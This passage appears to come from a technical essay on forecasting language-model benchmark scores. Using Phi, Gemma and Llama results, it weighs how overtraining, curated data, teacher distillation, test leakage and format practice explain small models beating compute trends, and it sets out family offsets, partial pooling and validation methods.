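How far practice transfers depends on how broad it is. In the experiments with matched web pages, the researchers also chose data to suit the 39 other benchmarks and then tested the models on the ten common ones. These models scored 65.0%, slightly above the 64.8% for models trained with the best existing filter. The benefit changed little over the first five benchmarks in the target set, then grew as the researchers added more. Phi-2's results look more like those of narrow preparation, because its multipliers were very large on HumanEval and GSM8K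 but small on HellaSwag.

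## Dividing the gap among its causes

Each possible cause of a small model's high scores should affect some kinds of test more than others. Comparing a model's scores across several kinds of test can therefore show which causes matter, but not exactly how much each one contributes. Several causes usually apply to each model that beats forecasts, and developers rarely publish the information needed to separate their effects.

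### What each cause predicts

The table gives the expected position of a small model relative to the compute trend, after the forecaster has corrected its token count.

| Cause | Public benchmarks | New questions of the same kind | Obscure facts | Following instructions | Users' preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | slightly below | slightly below | below | little effect | little effect |
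| Better data, chosen to teach reasoning | above in reasoning subjects | above | at or below | somewhat above | somewhat above |
| A teacher model | above | above | limited by size | above if the teacher also wrote sample replies | above if the teacher also wrote sample replies |
| Leaked questions | above | near the trend | near the trend | near the trend | near the trend |
| Practice at the test format | above | above | near the trend | near the trend | near the trend |

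Better data and practice produce similar results on new questions, so the remaining columns are the most useful for telling them apart. The last two columns are weaker evidence, because how well a model follows instructions and pleases users depends heavily on its instruction tuning, which can differ between two models with the same base.

### Phi's strong reasoning and weak recall

Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report*, which used the same test program for every model, shows a sharp contrast between reasoning and factual recall scores. The phi-3 models and Llama 3 8B are instruction-tuned.

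| Model | Parameters | GSM8K | HumanEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 61.1% | 59.0% | 45.2% |
| phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 82.5% | 58.5% | 64.0% |
| phi-3-small | 7 billion | 89.6% | 61.0% | 58.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 46.4% | 28.0% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 7 billion | 59.8% | 34.1% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 77.4% | 60.4% | 67.7% |

Phi-2 beat Mistral 7B by 15 points on arithmetic and 31 on programming, and lost by 30 on trivia. A recipe that made training more efficient for every kind of task would have raised all three scores. Phi-3-small also scored lower on factual recall than phi-3-mini, although it has nearly twice as many parameters and trained on more tokens, so recall can't depend on size alone.

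The contrast is stronger in Phi-4. Abdin and colleagues tested it on SimpleQA, which has short questions about obscure facts, and on IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. They also used ArenaHard, in which a language model judges replies to difficult user requests.

| Model | MATH | GPQA | SimpleQA | IFEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 80.4 | 56.1 | 3.0 | 63.0 | 75.4 |
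| phi-3-medium (14B) | 44.6 | 31.2 | 7.6 | 57.9 | 45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 75.6 | 42.9 | 5.4 | 78.7 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.3 | 49.1 | 20.9 | 89.3 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 50.6 | 39.4 | 84.8 | 75.6 |

Phi-4 has the highest scores in the table on MATH and GPQA and the lowest on SimpleQA. Its real lead over Llama 3.3 on MATH is probably smaller than the table shows, because Llama lost marks for formatting. Meta reports a MATH score of 77 for Llama 3.3.

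The drop in SimpleQA score from 7.6 for phi-3-medium to 3.0 for Phi-4 may reflect caution more than lost knowledge, though both scores are very low. Microsoft had trained Phi-4 to make up fewer answers, and a model gets no credit for declining to answer. Before this later training, Phi-4 was only 0.7 points behind phi-3-medium on TriviaQA. Factual errors remained after extra training in reasoning, and *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) still lists plausible but inaccurate or outdated statements among the model's limitations.

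On IFEval, a test of instruction following, Phi-4 scored 16 points below a Qwen model of the same size. This is consistent with training aimed narrowly at exam-style benchmarks, but Microsoft may instead have put less effort into training Phi-4 to follow the kind of instructions IFEval tests.

ArenaHard suggests the opposite, since Phi-4 nearly matched GPT-4o there. The benchmark's prompts are user requests that look little like exam questions, so neither leaked test questions nor exam practice would explain the result. But Microsoft had tuned Phi-4 on about 850,000 pairs of replies, with GPT-4o choosing the better one by accuracy, style and detail. This in effect trained Phi-4 to write replies that a model judge prefers, and a model also scores ArenaHard. Human votes would be a better check, and they can also favor a small model. Google reported that Gemma 2 2B beat GPT-3.5 in blind votes,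 although its MMLU score was far lower.

### Why parameter count limits stored facts

One method of long division works for every pair of numbers, but knowing when one bridge opened doesn't help a model work out when another did. The model has to store such facts individually, and its parameters can hold only a limited number of them.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity by training models on invented biographies that included details such as birth dates and employers. They calculated the minimum information each model must have stored to recall those details as accurately as it did. Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, phi-2 could hold 5.4 billion bits and Llama 2 70B 140 billion.

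These figures also show why overtraining is a poor way to add facts. Suppose one model trains on each fact 1,000 times. A second model has ten times as many parameters and trains on a tenth as much text, so it uses the same compute but trains on each fact 100 times. The larger model stores half as much per parameter but five times as much in total. An overtrained model should therefore recall fewer facts than a larger model with the same training compute, even if the two score similarly in arithmetic.

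For real models, the best estimate comes from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026). Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, on topics such as the founding years of museums and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added 15.9 points to the score, and size alone explained 91% of the variation.

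Newer models of a given size were hardly better at these questions. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Li repeated the calculation with developers' published scores on other benchmarks, and found that scores at fixed size rose by 1.99 points a month on GPQA, 0.82 on MMLU-Pro, 0.58 on MMLU and 0.03 on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA figure is based on only ten models, but it is consistent with the result from the 100 models.

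Small models have therefore scored higher on exams since 2023 without storing many more facts. Li concludes that developers have learned to fit more reasoning ability into the same number of parameters. But practice at the test format would also produce this result, and in the 56-model study, fine-tuning older and newer models equally removed the newer models' lead on GPQA.

The choice of training text matters too. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models to list academic references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed and had the right details. They fitted

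quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, P is the number of parameters and S is the number of published works on the topic, a stand-in for how often it appears in training data. Across 16 models, the two variables explained 60% of the variation in quality. In the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in size added about 22 points within the Llama family, and a topic with ten times as many publications added about 8.

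Size therefore explains only part of phi-2's weak recall. Mistral 7B has about 2.6 times as many parameters, which by Li's average slope would give it a lead of 7 points. Even at the level of obscurity where size mattered most, the lead would be only 12 points. The actual gap on TriviaQA was 30 points. Li's results come from a different test, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Microsoft's choice of data accounts for more than half of the gap.

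In the experiments behind Phi-4, a model trained on a mixture with more synthetic text and filtered web pages scored 6.9 points higher on TriviaQA than one trained on the final mixture, but 4.3 points lower on HumanEval. Abdin and colleagues also found that models trained only on synthetic text hallucinated more. Microsoft could have built a Phi model that did better on trivia, but it would probably have been worse at programming.

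Filtering training text doesn't have to reduce recall. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven eighths of the text was useless and each useful fact appeared 100 times, a model stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the useless text. The loss was much smaller when each fact appeared 1,000 times. Removing junk can therefore make room for facts, but developers of reasoning models may not use that room for the facts that trivia tests cover.

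A model can also answer wrongly when it has stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but failed to produce. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts never stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. As the models grew, more of their remaining errors came from failures to retrieve stored facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly, and only 11% to 12% when they reasoned first. Limited capacity is a good explanation for weak recall in a model of phi-2's size, but a worse one in very large models.

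### Regression across 92 models

Researchers can also look for causes by comparing many models. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, collected 92 base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, including phi-1.5 and phi-2. They recorded each model's size, token count, architecture and mix of training text, including the shares of code, books and web pages.

They then trained decision trees to predict benchmark scores from these features. A decision tree repeatedly splits the models into groups by questions such as "more than 20% code?" They fitted the trees to two thirds of the models and tested them on the remaining third, repeating this until each third had been the test set once. The next table gives the average error in percentage points.

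| Benchmark | Guessing the median score | Size and tokens only | With data and architecture | Reduction from the added features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 | 28% |
| GSM8K | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 | 16% |
| HumanEval | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 | 14% |
| MMLU | 12.25 | 3.97 | 3.54 | 11% |

The added features reduced prediction error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. Model size and the number of training tokens provided most of the predictive power on GSM8K and MMLU but much less on HumanEval, where the amount of code in the training data matters more.

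The 3% to 28% range may understate the effect of data quality, because an average error can hide a large error on one unusual model. Phi-2 scored 51 points above the Llama 2 trend on GSM8K, but removing an error of that size for one model out of 92 would lower the average by only 0.55 points. The analysis may also count some of the effect of data as an effect of scale, because token counts can identify a model family. All the Llama 2 models were trained on 2 trillion tokens, so a decision tree could use that number to recognize the family and its date.

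Many developers don't disclose their training data, so Liu and colleagues also looked for traces of it in the models' output. They had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts from only the marker that begins a text, because a base model without a prompt tends to produce text like its training data. Among the models whose data was known, the share of web-like text in their output correlated strongly (0.92) with the share of web pages in their training data.

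The Phi models and SmolLM, Hugging Face's family of small models also trained on synthetic text, used question words such as "how", "why" and "which" more often than other models. Liu and colleagues infer that the training data for these models contained many questions with answers. Models that wrote more question-filled text also tended to do better on ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande.

Both main explanations of the Phi scores predict this. A model may learn science from textbook exercises, but seeing many questions with answers also gives it practice with the exam format. The signal is useful for spotting models that deserve a closer look, since it requires only the model itself, but it can't show whether scientific knowledge or familiarity with the format raised the scores. Measures of style, such as the frequency of certain words, also matched the actual training data less closely than broad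 categories did.

Liu and colleagues make no causal claim, because they observed models that others had built for their own reasons. Developers tend to release models that turned out well, and choices of data and architecture change together over time. They tested two of their findings by training models with 460 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each. The results mostly confirmed that some code in the training data improves performance on language tasks but too much lowers it, and that more web text goes with lower scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They did not test their finding about question words this way.

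### Why the shares depend on the order

A larger regression would not solve the main problem, which is that the causes occur together. Phi-4 had about 700 training tokens per parameter, and 40% of its training tokens were synthetic text from stronger models. Gemma 3 4B had 1,000 tokens per parameter and a teacher. Suppose a researcher fits

log₁₀ multiplier = a × synthetic text + b × teacher + error

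with each cause marked 1 if present and 0 if absent. If every model with synthetic text also had a teacher, and no other model did, the data would determine a + b but neither number separately. More models of the same kind would not help. The researcher needs some with one cause and not the other, such as a model trained on textbooks by human authors.

Even a forecaster who knew the effect of every cause would have to choose how to divide the credit. Suppose a model has phi-2's compute and two improvements, each equivalent to using five times as much compute. On the Llama 2 curve for GSM8K, the model would score 5% with neither improvement, 18% with one and 47% with both. The improvement the forecaster adds first gets credit for 13 points and the other gets 29, although they are equally effective, because the S-curve is steeper in the middle.

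Compute multipliers avoid this problem if the causes work independently, because each cause then has the same multiplier whichever is counted first, and two multipliers of 5 give 25 together. But causes can overlap. Suppose better data alone is worth a multiplier of 4 and distillation from a teacher model alone is worth 3. Together they might be worth only 6 instead of 12, because the model learns some of the same things from both.

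| Cause | Credit if data comes first | Credit if the teacher comes first | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | 4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Teacher | 1.5 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Both together | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The last column averages each cause's effect over every order, a standard solution known as the Shapley value. (The averages here are geometric means.) This method treats the causes equally, and the shares always combine to the right total. But it requires scores for four versions of the model: one with neither cause, one with each cause alone, and one with both. Five causes would require 32 versions, and developers usually train only one.

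Such overlaps occur in practice. When Abdin and colleagues compared data mixtures for Phi-4, those with the most synthetic text were slightly ahead after the main training run, but the difference largely disappeared after instruction tuning. An estimate of the value of synthetic text would therefore depend on whether it was made before or after that stage.

### A ledger for phi-2

Phi-2 is the best candidate for dividing the whole gap among its causes, because its token count is public and outsiders have tested it on new questions. On GSM8K it scored about the same as Llama 2 70B, which has 26 times as many parameters. The calculation starts with the multiplier C_eq / C, where C_eq is the compute Llama 2 would need to match phi-2's score and C is the compute spent on phi-2. Testing phi-2 on new questions corrects C_eq for any inflation of the score. Using the true token count and adding the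 teacher model's compute corrects C.

| Step | Factor removed | Multiplier left | Points above the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2's size, assuming 20 tokens per parameter | – | about 1,000 | 56 |
| Use the actual token count | 26 | 39 | 51 |
| Use new questions (GSM1k) | 1.1 to 1.6 | 25 to 35 | 42 to 50 |
| Add the compute a teacher used to write the text | 1.4 to 4 | 6 to 26 | 32 to 49 |

A forecaster who knew only phi-2's size would assume 54 billion training tokens and 8.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and would predict a GSM8K score of 0.3%. Microsoft Research trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Using the true token count removes nearly half of the gap on a logarithmic scale but only 5 of the 56 points, because the Llama 2 curve is almost flat at such low scores. Any estimate of the share of the gap that overtraining explains should therefore state which scale it uses.

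**The fresh test.** The range in the table comes from the margin of error on the 6.2-point drop that Zhang and colleagues measured. The later figures would be about a fifth lower if the starting multiplier were 30 or 32, the values found under other test conditions, instead of 39.

Estimating the compute spent on teaching phi-2 is the least certain step, because Microsoft Research doesn't say how much of phi-2's training text was synthetic or which model wrote it. The low estimate assumes that phi-2 reused the 20 billion synthetic tokens made for phi-1.5, and the high estimate assumes ten times as many. Both assume that a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, wrote the text. Both also include the compute for phi-1.5, from which Microsoft transferred knowledge to phi-2. On these assumptions, writing the synthetic text took between 7 × 10²¹ and 7 × 10²² FLOP, compared with 2.3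 × 10²² for phi-2's own training, though a larger model would have used more to write it.

Counting the teacher's training compute as well would remove most of the remaining gap. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, nearly 14 times as much as phi-2. Adding all of that lowers the multiplier to between 1.4 and 2.3. Abdin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the earlier Phi models "largely distill" the abilities of GPT-4, so a forecast of when an ability will first appear should include the teacher's training compute.

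In the ledger, the order of corrections affects each cause's share. In the order used above, correcting the token count removes a factor of 26, and then adding the low estimate of the teacher's compute removes a factor of 1.4. If the forecaster adds the teacher's compute first, that step removes a factor of 10 and correcting the token count removes 3.4. The remaining multiplier is the same in either order.

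After these steps, a factor of 6 to 26 remains. Careful selection and organization of the text could explain some of it, but the range of 2 to 10 for better data can't be added to the table as another row, because it already includes the benefit of text from a stronger model. If it replaces the teacher account instead, dividing 25 to 35 by 2 to 10 leaves a factor of about 2.5 to 17.

Practice at arithmetic word problems is the most likely explanation for much of that remainder. In the 56-model study, the newer models' lead on GSM8K amounted to a factor of 2.4, and it disappeared once older and newer models had equal practice. If phi-2 had the same advantage, the remainder would fall to between 1 and 7. This correction may be too large, because training data looks better partly when it suits the test, or too small, because phi-2 may have had much more practice than a typical newer model.

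Phi-2's multiplier was 14 on MMLU and 2 on HellaSwag. Neither benchmark has a fresh test, so the only adjustment is for the teacher, which lowers the multipliers to between 3 and 10 on MMLU and between 0.5 and 1.5 on HellaSwag. There may therefore be no gap left to explain on HellaSwag. The same adjustment still leaves a factor of more than 50 on HumanEval, though that figure relies on extrapolation.

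In Microsoft's averages for groups of benchmarks, phi-2 was about level with Llama 2 70B in common sense (68.8 to 69.2), behind in language understanding (62.0 to 67.6) and well ahead only in coding. A better architecture or training method would probably have helped in all of these areas. Most of the unexplained advantage is in code and arithmetic, so training text aimed at those subjects is a more likely cause, whether it taught general skills or mainly the form of the test.

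## Adjusting the next forecast

The causes of phi-2's high score matter to a forecaster only if they will affect the next model too. That depends on whether the forecast is for a new model from a family with published scores, a model from a developer with no track record, or the frontier, meaning the strongest models anyone will have by some date.

### Which causes carry forward

| Cause of past gaps | New model from a known family | Model from an unknown family | Frontier |
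|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | use the planned token count | use the range typical of recent models | no bonus; use total compute |
| Better data | carries forward, but probably shrinks with scale | use the average of recent families | count only gains seen in large models |
| Help from a teacher | carries forward while the developer has a stronger model | use the average, with a wide range | does not carry forward |
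| Leaked questions | may recur on the same benchmark, but not on new questions | unpredictable | no gain in ability |
| Practice at the test format | likely to recur in the same format | already part of a trend fitted to recent models | raises scores more than ability |

If earlier models in a family beat their forecasts, a forecaster can often adjust the next one without knowing why. Whatever raised the earlier scores will probably raise the next model's score too, as long as the developer keeps the same recipe and the benchmark stays the same. The cause becomes important when something changes, for example if the benchmark gets new questions, the developer can no longer distill from a teacher model, or the training run is much larger.

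### Family offsets

The simplest way to use a family's record is to add a constant to the compute trend:

logit(s) = k(log₁₀ C − m) + u_f

All families share k and m, and family f has an offset u_f, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(u_f/k).

The Phi series shows how much this adjustment helps. The next table gives two forecasts of each model's MMLU score, one from the Llama 2 curve alone and one from the same curve with the preceding Phi model's multiplier applied.

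| Model | Llama 2 curve alone | With the preceding model's multiplier | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 34.4% | 68.4% | 57.9% |
| phi-3-mini | 42.8% | 72.2% | 68.8% |
| phi-3-small | 52.8% | 79.5% | 75.7% |
| phi-3-medium | 61.0% | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Phi-4 | 69.8% | 84.6% | 84.8% |

The offset cuts the average error from 21 points to 4.5. But four of the five forecasts are too high, because the multiplier shrank as the models grew. A forecaster who noticed this by phi-3-small could have reduced the multiplier a little for each new forecast.

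Ruan and colleagues' law gives each family its own slope as well as its own starting level, and estimating both takes several models per family. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, made only the starting level specific to the family, so that one model is enough. They assume that a few underlying skills determine all benchmark scores. For each skill,

θ = α_f + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ (log N)(log D)

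and the score on a benchmark is

score = g + (1 − g) σ(λ·θ + b)

where σ is again the logistic function, λ holds the benchmark's weight on each skill, and b reflects how easy the benchmark is. In some versions, the program learns the shape of the S-curve from the data. Every family has the same β values. The term α_f measures how efficiently a family turns size and tokens into skill, and it absorbs everything else about the recipe, including data quality and later training.

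Sharing skills across benchmarks also leaves fewer parameters to estimate. With 30 families, 12 benchmarks and three skills, Sloth has 159 parameters, compared with 396 for a model that fits a separate compute trend to each benchmark, with an offset for every family.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth, their scaling law, on scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. For each model family they tested, they fitted the law to the other families plus the test family's smallest model, then predicted the scores of its larger models. They treated base and instruction-tuned models as separate families, and when testing one, they left the other out of the fit. Sloth's average error was usually similar to or lower than that of the alternatives.

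For Yi-1.5, a model family from the Chinese company 01.AI, adjusting for the family reduced forecast error more than Sloth's elaborate model of skills did. On six benchmarks, a compute trend with no family term was off by 11.0 points on average. Adding an offset estimated from the smallest Yi model reduced the error to 2.3 points. Sloth with three skills was off by 1.7 points with a term for Yi and 6.1 points without one.

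Maia Polo and colleagues also gave each family its own slope, estimated from its two smallest models. The compute trend's error for Yi-1.5 was then 6.5 points, worse than with an offset alone. This test covered only the largest Yi model, but that model was probably not much harder to predict, because Sloth with two skills did about equally well in both tests (2.2 and 2.1 points). Two models are too few to estimate a slope reliably.

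### Prediction intervals

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to give a range for each forecast. It treats a family's α_f as a random draw from a bell curve that describes all families. The data covered 285 models from 170 families, an average of fewer than two per family, so the estimates for most families have to draw on data from the others.

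To make an interval, their program repeatedly draws a plausible set of fitted parameters, a plausible α_f given the scores of the family's known models, and then a score. It reports the range that contains the middle 95% of these scores. As good 95% intervals should, the intervals contained nearly all the actual scores of held-out models such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, whose families had smaller models in the fit. Intervals that are too wide would also pass this test, but most of these were fairly narrow, except on GPQA and on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories.

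Most of the intervals' width came from the scatter of individual scores around the fitted curve, and little came from uncertainty about the curve itself. Collecting more models would not narrow the intervals much, then, because the scatter would remain.

Cai and colleagues also compared the average errors of several methods on held-out models.

| Method | 12 benchmarks | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
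| Compute only | 14.2 points | 9.1 | 11.3 |
| Size and tokens | 11.0 | 10.4 | 17.4 |
| Compute and family offset | 4.8 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Size, tokens and family offset | 6.1 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| Sloth, three skills | 5.9 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| Cai and colleagues, four skills | 7.1 | 9.5 | 7.9 |

The simplest method with a family offset had the lowest average error, though its lead over Sloth is within the margin of error. Errors above 20 points on GPQA and MuSR inflate the compute-only average, but the offset also cut the error by more than half on MMLU and GSM8K.

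These are probably errors for known families. The paper's appendix describes leaving out the test models' whole families, but estimating a family's offset requires at least one of its members, and the main experiment kept the smaller models from those families. The two studies share authors and much of their data, so they are not independent evidence.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses a different problem with known families. If a benchmark is so hard that a family's smaller models all score zero, their scores don't help predict how the larger ones will do. The researchers therefore gave the models hints of varying strength with each question. They fitted one law to the scores at all eleven hint levels and used it to predict how the family's largest models would do without hints.

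### How much of a sibling's lead to expect again

A sibling's lead over the trend is partly due to its recipe and partly luck, so a forecast should carry over only some of it. Partial pooling calculates how much. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that family offsets vary with a standard deviation τ of 7 points, and that models within a family scatter around their family's offset with a standard deviation ω of 3 points. One sibling has scored 10 points above the trend. If r is the average lead of n siblings, then

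expected offset = r × τ² / (τ² + ω²/n)

With one sibling, this is 10 × 49/58, or about 8.4 points. The forecast for the next model is uncertain because one sibling does not determine the family's offset exactly, and because the new model will have its own scatter:

predictive variance = 1 / (1/τ² + n/ω²) + ω²

The variance is then 7.6 + 9 = 16.6, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. For an unknown family, the expected offset is zero and the standard deviation is √(49 + 9), or about 7.6 points.

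| Known siblings | Expected offset | Standard deviation | 95% range relative to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 7.6 | −15 to +15 |
| one, at +10 | +8.4 | 4.1 | 0 to +16 |
| two, averaging +10 | +9.2 | 3.6 | +2 to +16 |
| five, averaging +10 | +9.6 | 3.3 | +3 to +16 |

The first sibling removes nearly half of the uncertainty, and further siblings remove much less. The standard deviation cannot fall below 3, because that much scatter remains even when the family's offset is known exactly.

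The expected offset depends heavily on the two standard deviations. If families varied by only 3 points and models within a family by 7, the offset would be 1.6 points instead of 8.4. Estimating both standard deviations requires data from more than a handful of real families, because an estimate of τ = 7 from five families is compatible with a true value from about 4 to 20.

Partial pooling also helps when a sibling attracted attention because of its high score, as long as the families used to estimate τ include ordinary ones. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that the very top of a ranking is particularly unreliable. It re-ranked more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard by estimated general ability, after accounting for differences between contributors and types of tuning. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the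 top 1% did.

The example uses benchmark points for simplicity, which works well when all the scores are near the middle of the S-curve. Otherwise, it is better to do the same calculation in logits and convert the answer back to points.

### Off-trend models in the fitting set

A forecaster also has to decide how to treat models like phi-2 when fitting the trend, because one such model can badly distort a fit to only a few models. Adding phi-2 to the three Llama 2 models lowers the slope k on GSM8K from 1.99 to 0.14 and the predicted score at 10²⁵ FLOP from 91% to 41%.

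Keeping every model prevents the forecaster from shaping the trend by choosing models, and it suits a forecast of the typical new release. But developers have applied distillation and synthetic data most heavily to small models. Keeping those models without correction raises the low-compute end of the curve and makes compute look less useful than it is.

Dropping distilled models keeps the meaning of the trend clear, and Ho and colleagues left them out for this reason. The rule for dropping models has to depend on how developers made them, such as "no known teacher", and the forecaster should set it before looking at the scores. Dropping models because they scored too high makes the trend fit neatly but the forecast too low.

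Down-weighting outliers is a compromise between keeping and excluding them. Maia Polo and colleagues used the Huber loss, which penalizes small errors by their square but large ones only in proportion to their size, so the forecaster doesn't have to decide which models are outliers. However, a model trained with a better recipe looks like an outlier until other developers adopt the recipe. Qwen1.5, for example, closed much of phi-2's lead on MMLU within two months. Down-weighting phi-2 would have given less weight to an early sign of how other models would improve.

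Giving phi-2 its own family offset avoids much of this trade-off. A single model with its own offset has no effect on the slope, so k returns to 1.99, and the forecaster can still use phi-2's lead to predict the next Phi model.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found outliers in every model family, so it predicts high scores by fitting a curve near the top of the range at each level of compute. The fit penalizes predictions that are too low more than predictions that are too high. To find the level that 95% of models stay below, for example, it weights each point of underprediction 19 times as heavily as a point of overprediction. The curve estimates what a developer could achieve with a given amount of compute and good post-training. It is a poor guide to the average release, and leaked test questions can raise it. The paper also warns that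 the true limit may be higher if its data contains too few models made with an unusually good recipe.

### Adding variables to the trend

Another option is to explain the outliers with extra variables.

| Variable | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per parameter | known for many models, and accounts for compute lost to overtraining | its effect on scores is small and hard to estimate |
| Use of a teacher | could explain why only the smaller Gemma 2 models beat the trend | developers often don't disclose it, and a yes-or-no variable ignores the teacher's quality |
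| Share of synthetic text | could separate recipes like Phi's from ordinary ones | rarely published, and usually high only when a stronger model wrote the text |
| Release date | always known, and reflects general progress and growing practice at tests | does not identify a cause, and assumes that progress continues at the same pace |

Cai and colleagues propose adding synthetic data as a variable in future work. Their comparison shows that extra variables can make forecasts more or less accurate. Using model size and training tokens separately, instead of compute alone, lowered the average error from 14.2 to 11.0 points when the method had no family offsets, but raised it from 4.8 to 6.1 points when offsets were included.

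Estimates of the effects of model size and training tokens also vary between studies. At a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, Maia Polo and colleagues' fit puts the best model for reasoning, a skill that includes mathematics, at about 0.9 billion parameters and 0.2 trillion tokens. For mathematics at the same budget, Cai and colleagues' fit gives 0.07 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. For common-sense tests such as HellaSwag, Cai and colleagues' fit instead favors a larger model and fewer tokens than Maia Polo and colleagues' fit does. A scaling law can predict scores fairly well and still give unreliable estimates of the effect of changing one input.

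Teacher use and synthetic text usually vary little within a family, so a data set with 100 models from ten families has only about ten independent observations of each. Four meaningless variables fitted to ten family offsets will appear to explain 44% of the variation on average, but they will make the errors for new families about 40% larger than using no variables. With so few families, release date and at most one other variable are about as much as the data can support.

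### Testing the forecast on whole families

Forecasters usually test a method by fitting it to some models and predicting the rest. If they split the models randomly, most test models will have siblings in the fitting set, and the method can learn the family's offset from them. In the invented example, the forecast error has a standard deviation of 4.1 points for models with one known sibling and 7.6 points for a new developer's model. A forecaster who measured the error at 4.1 on a random split would therefore underestimate it for a new developer's model.

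Liu and colleagues split their models at random because they had too few for a more demanding test. Their finding that details of data and architecture improve predictions may therefore hold for new models from familiar families but not for new families. They also note that decision trees predict poorly beyond the range of the models used to fit them.

To test a forecast for unknown families, the forecaster removes one family at a time, refits the forecast without it and predicts the performance of its models. The forecaster also has to redo any choice of variables or outlier rules each time, because otherwise the removed family has already influenced the method. Instruction-tuned versions, fine-tuned copies and merged models belong in the same family as the base model they came from. Averaging the errors within each family before averaging across families prevents one large family from dominating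 the result.

To test forecasts for a known family, the forecaster returns its smallest model to the fitting data, uses that model to estimate the family's offset, and predicts the larger models, as Maia Polo and colleagues did. Testing a frontier forecast requires splitting the models by date and compute, then fitting to the older, smaller ones and testing on the newer, larger ones.

Grouping is especially important for public leaderboards. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed copies of a few base models, so treating them as independent makes results look more precise than they are. In the invented example, 20 models from one family provide as much information about the general trend as 1.2 models from separate families.

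Hardy and colleagues also measured how consistent the effect of model size is. They compared the square of the average slope with the variance of slopes across benchmarks, contributors, architectures and types of tuning:

reliability = (average slope)² / ((average slope)² + variance of slopes)

For raw benchmark scores, this measure was 0.53, meaning the spread in slopes was almost as large as the average slope. A similar measure for estimated general ability was 0.97. A small model's lead on one benchmark may therefore grow or shrink in a larger sibling, so the error should be estimated from tests on larger siblings.

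Forecasters depend much less on a new model's family when they have some of the model's own results. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested methods that estimate a model's full score from its answers to a tenth of the questions. Leaving out whole families, including Qwen and Llama, made almost all of these methods only slightly less accurate. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses scores and losses from earlier in a model's training to predict its later scores on 66 tasks. The average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-curve, and the method also worked on families that were not in its training data. But all these methods need a model that is at least partly trained.

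### Why distillation doesn't raise the frontier forecast

Gemma 2 9B's MMLU multiplier of 2.2 may not apply to a frontier run, because the 9B model was trained with a teacher model and the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to use as a teacher. Applying the multiplier to a planned run of 10²⁶ FLOP would mean predicting the score of a 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model. Gemma 2 27B, which had no teacher, scored below the Llama 2 trend on MMLU.

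Lu and Liu found that a teacher no better than its student can still help a little, so distillation's effect at the frontier may not be zero. A developer can also improve a model without a stronger one by having it attempt many problems and training it on the answers that pass an automatic check. A frontier forecast should include such gains if experiments on large models show them, but a small distilled model's lead is not evidence of their size.

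A company might also keep its strongest model private and release a smaller model distilled from it. Forecasts of the best public model should allow for this, but forecasts of when an ability will first exist should use the private model's compute and date.

Even the advantage a small model gets from better data may disappear at the frontier. The Phi models' MMLU multiplier roughly halved with each tenfold increase in compute. If that trend continued, the multiplier would reach about 1 at 10²⁶ FLOP, leaving no advantage over the Llama 2 recipe. This is a long extrapolation from six models, and data for much larger models might improve in other ways. But it is a reason to assume no bonus for large models until there is evidence of one.

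### A worked forecast

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company plans to release a 4-billion-parameter model, and a forecaster wants to predict its score on a benchmark where guessing almost never succeeds. The company has not announced the number of training tokens. The forecaster's best guess is 12 trillion, with a 95% range of 8 to 18 trillion. The planned compute is then

C = 6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

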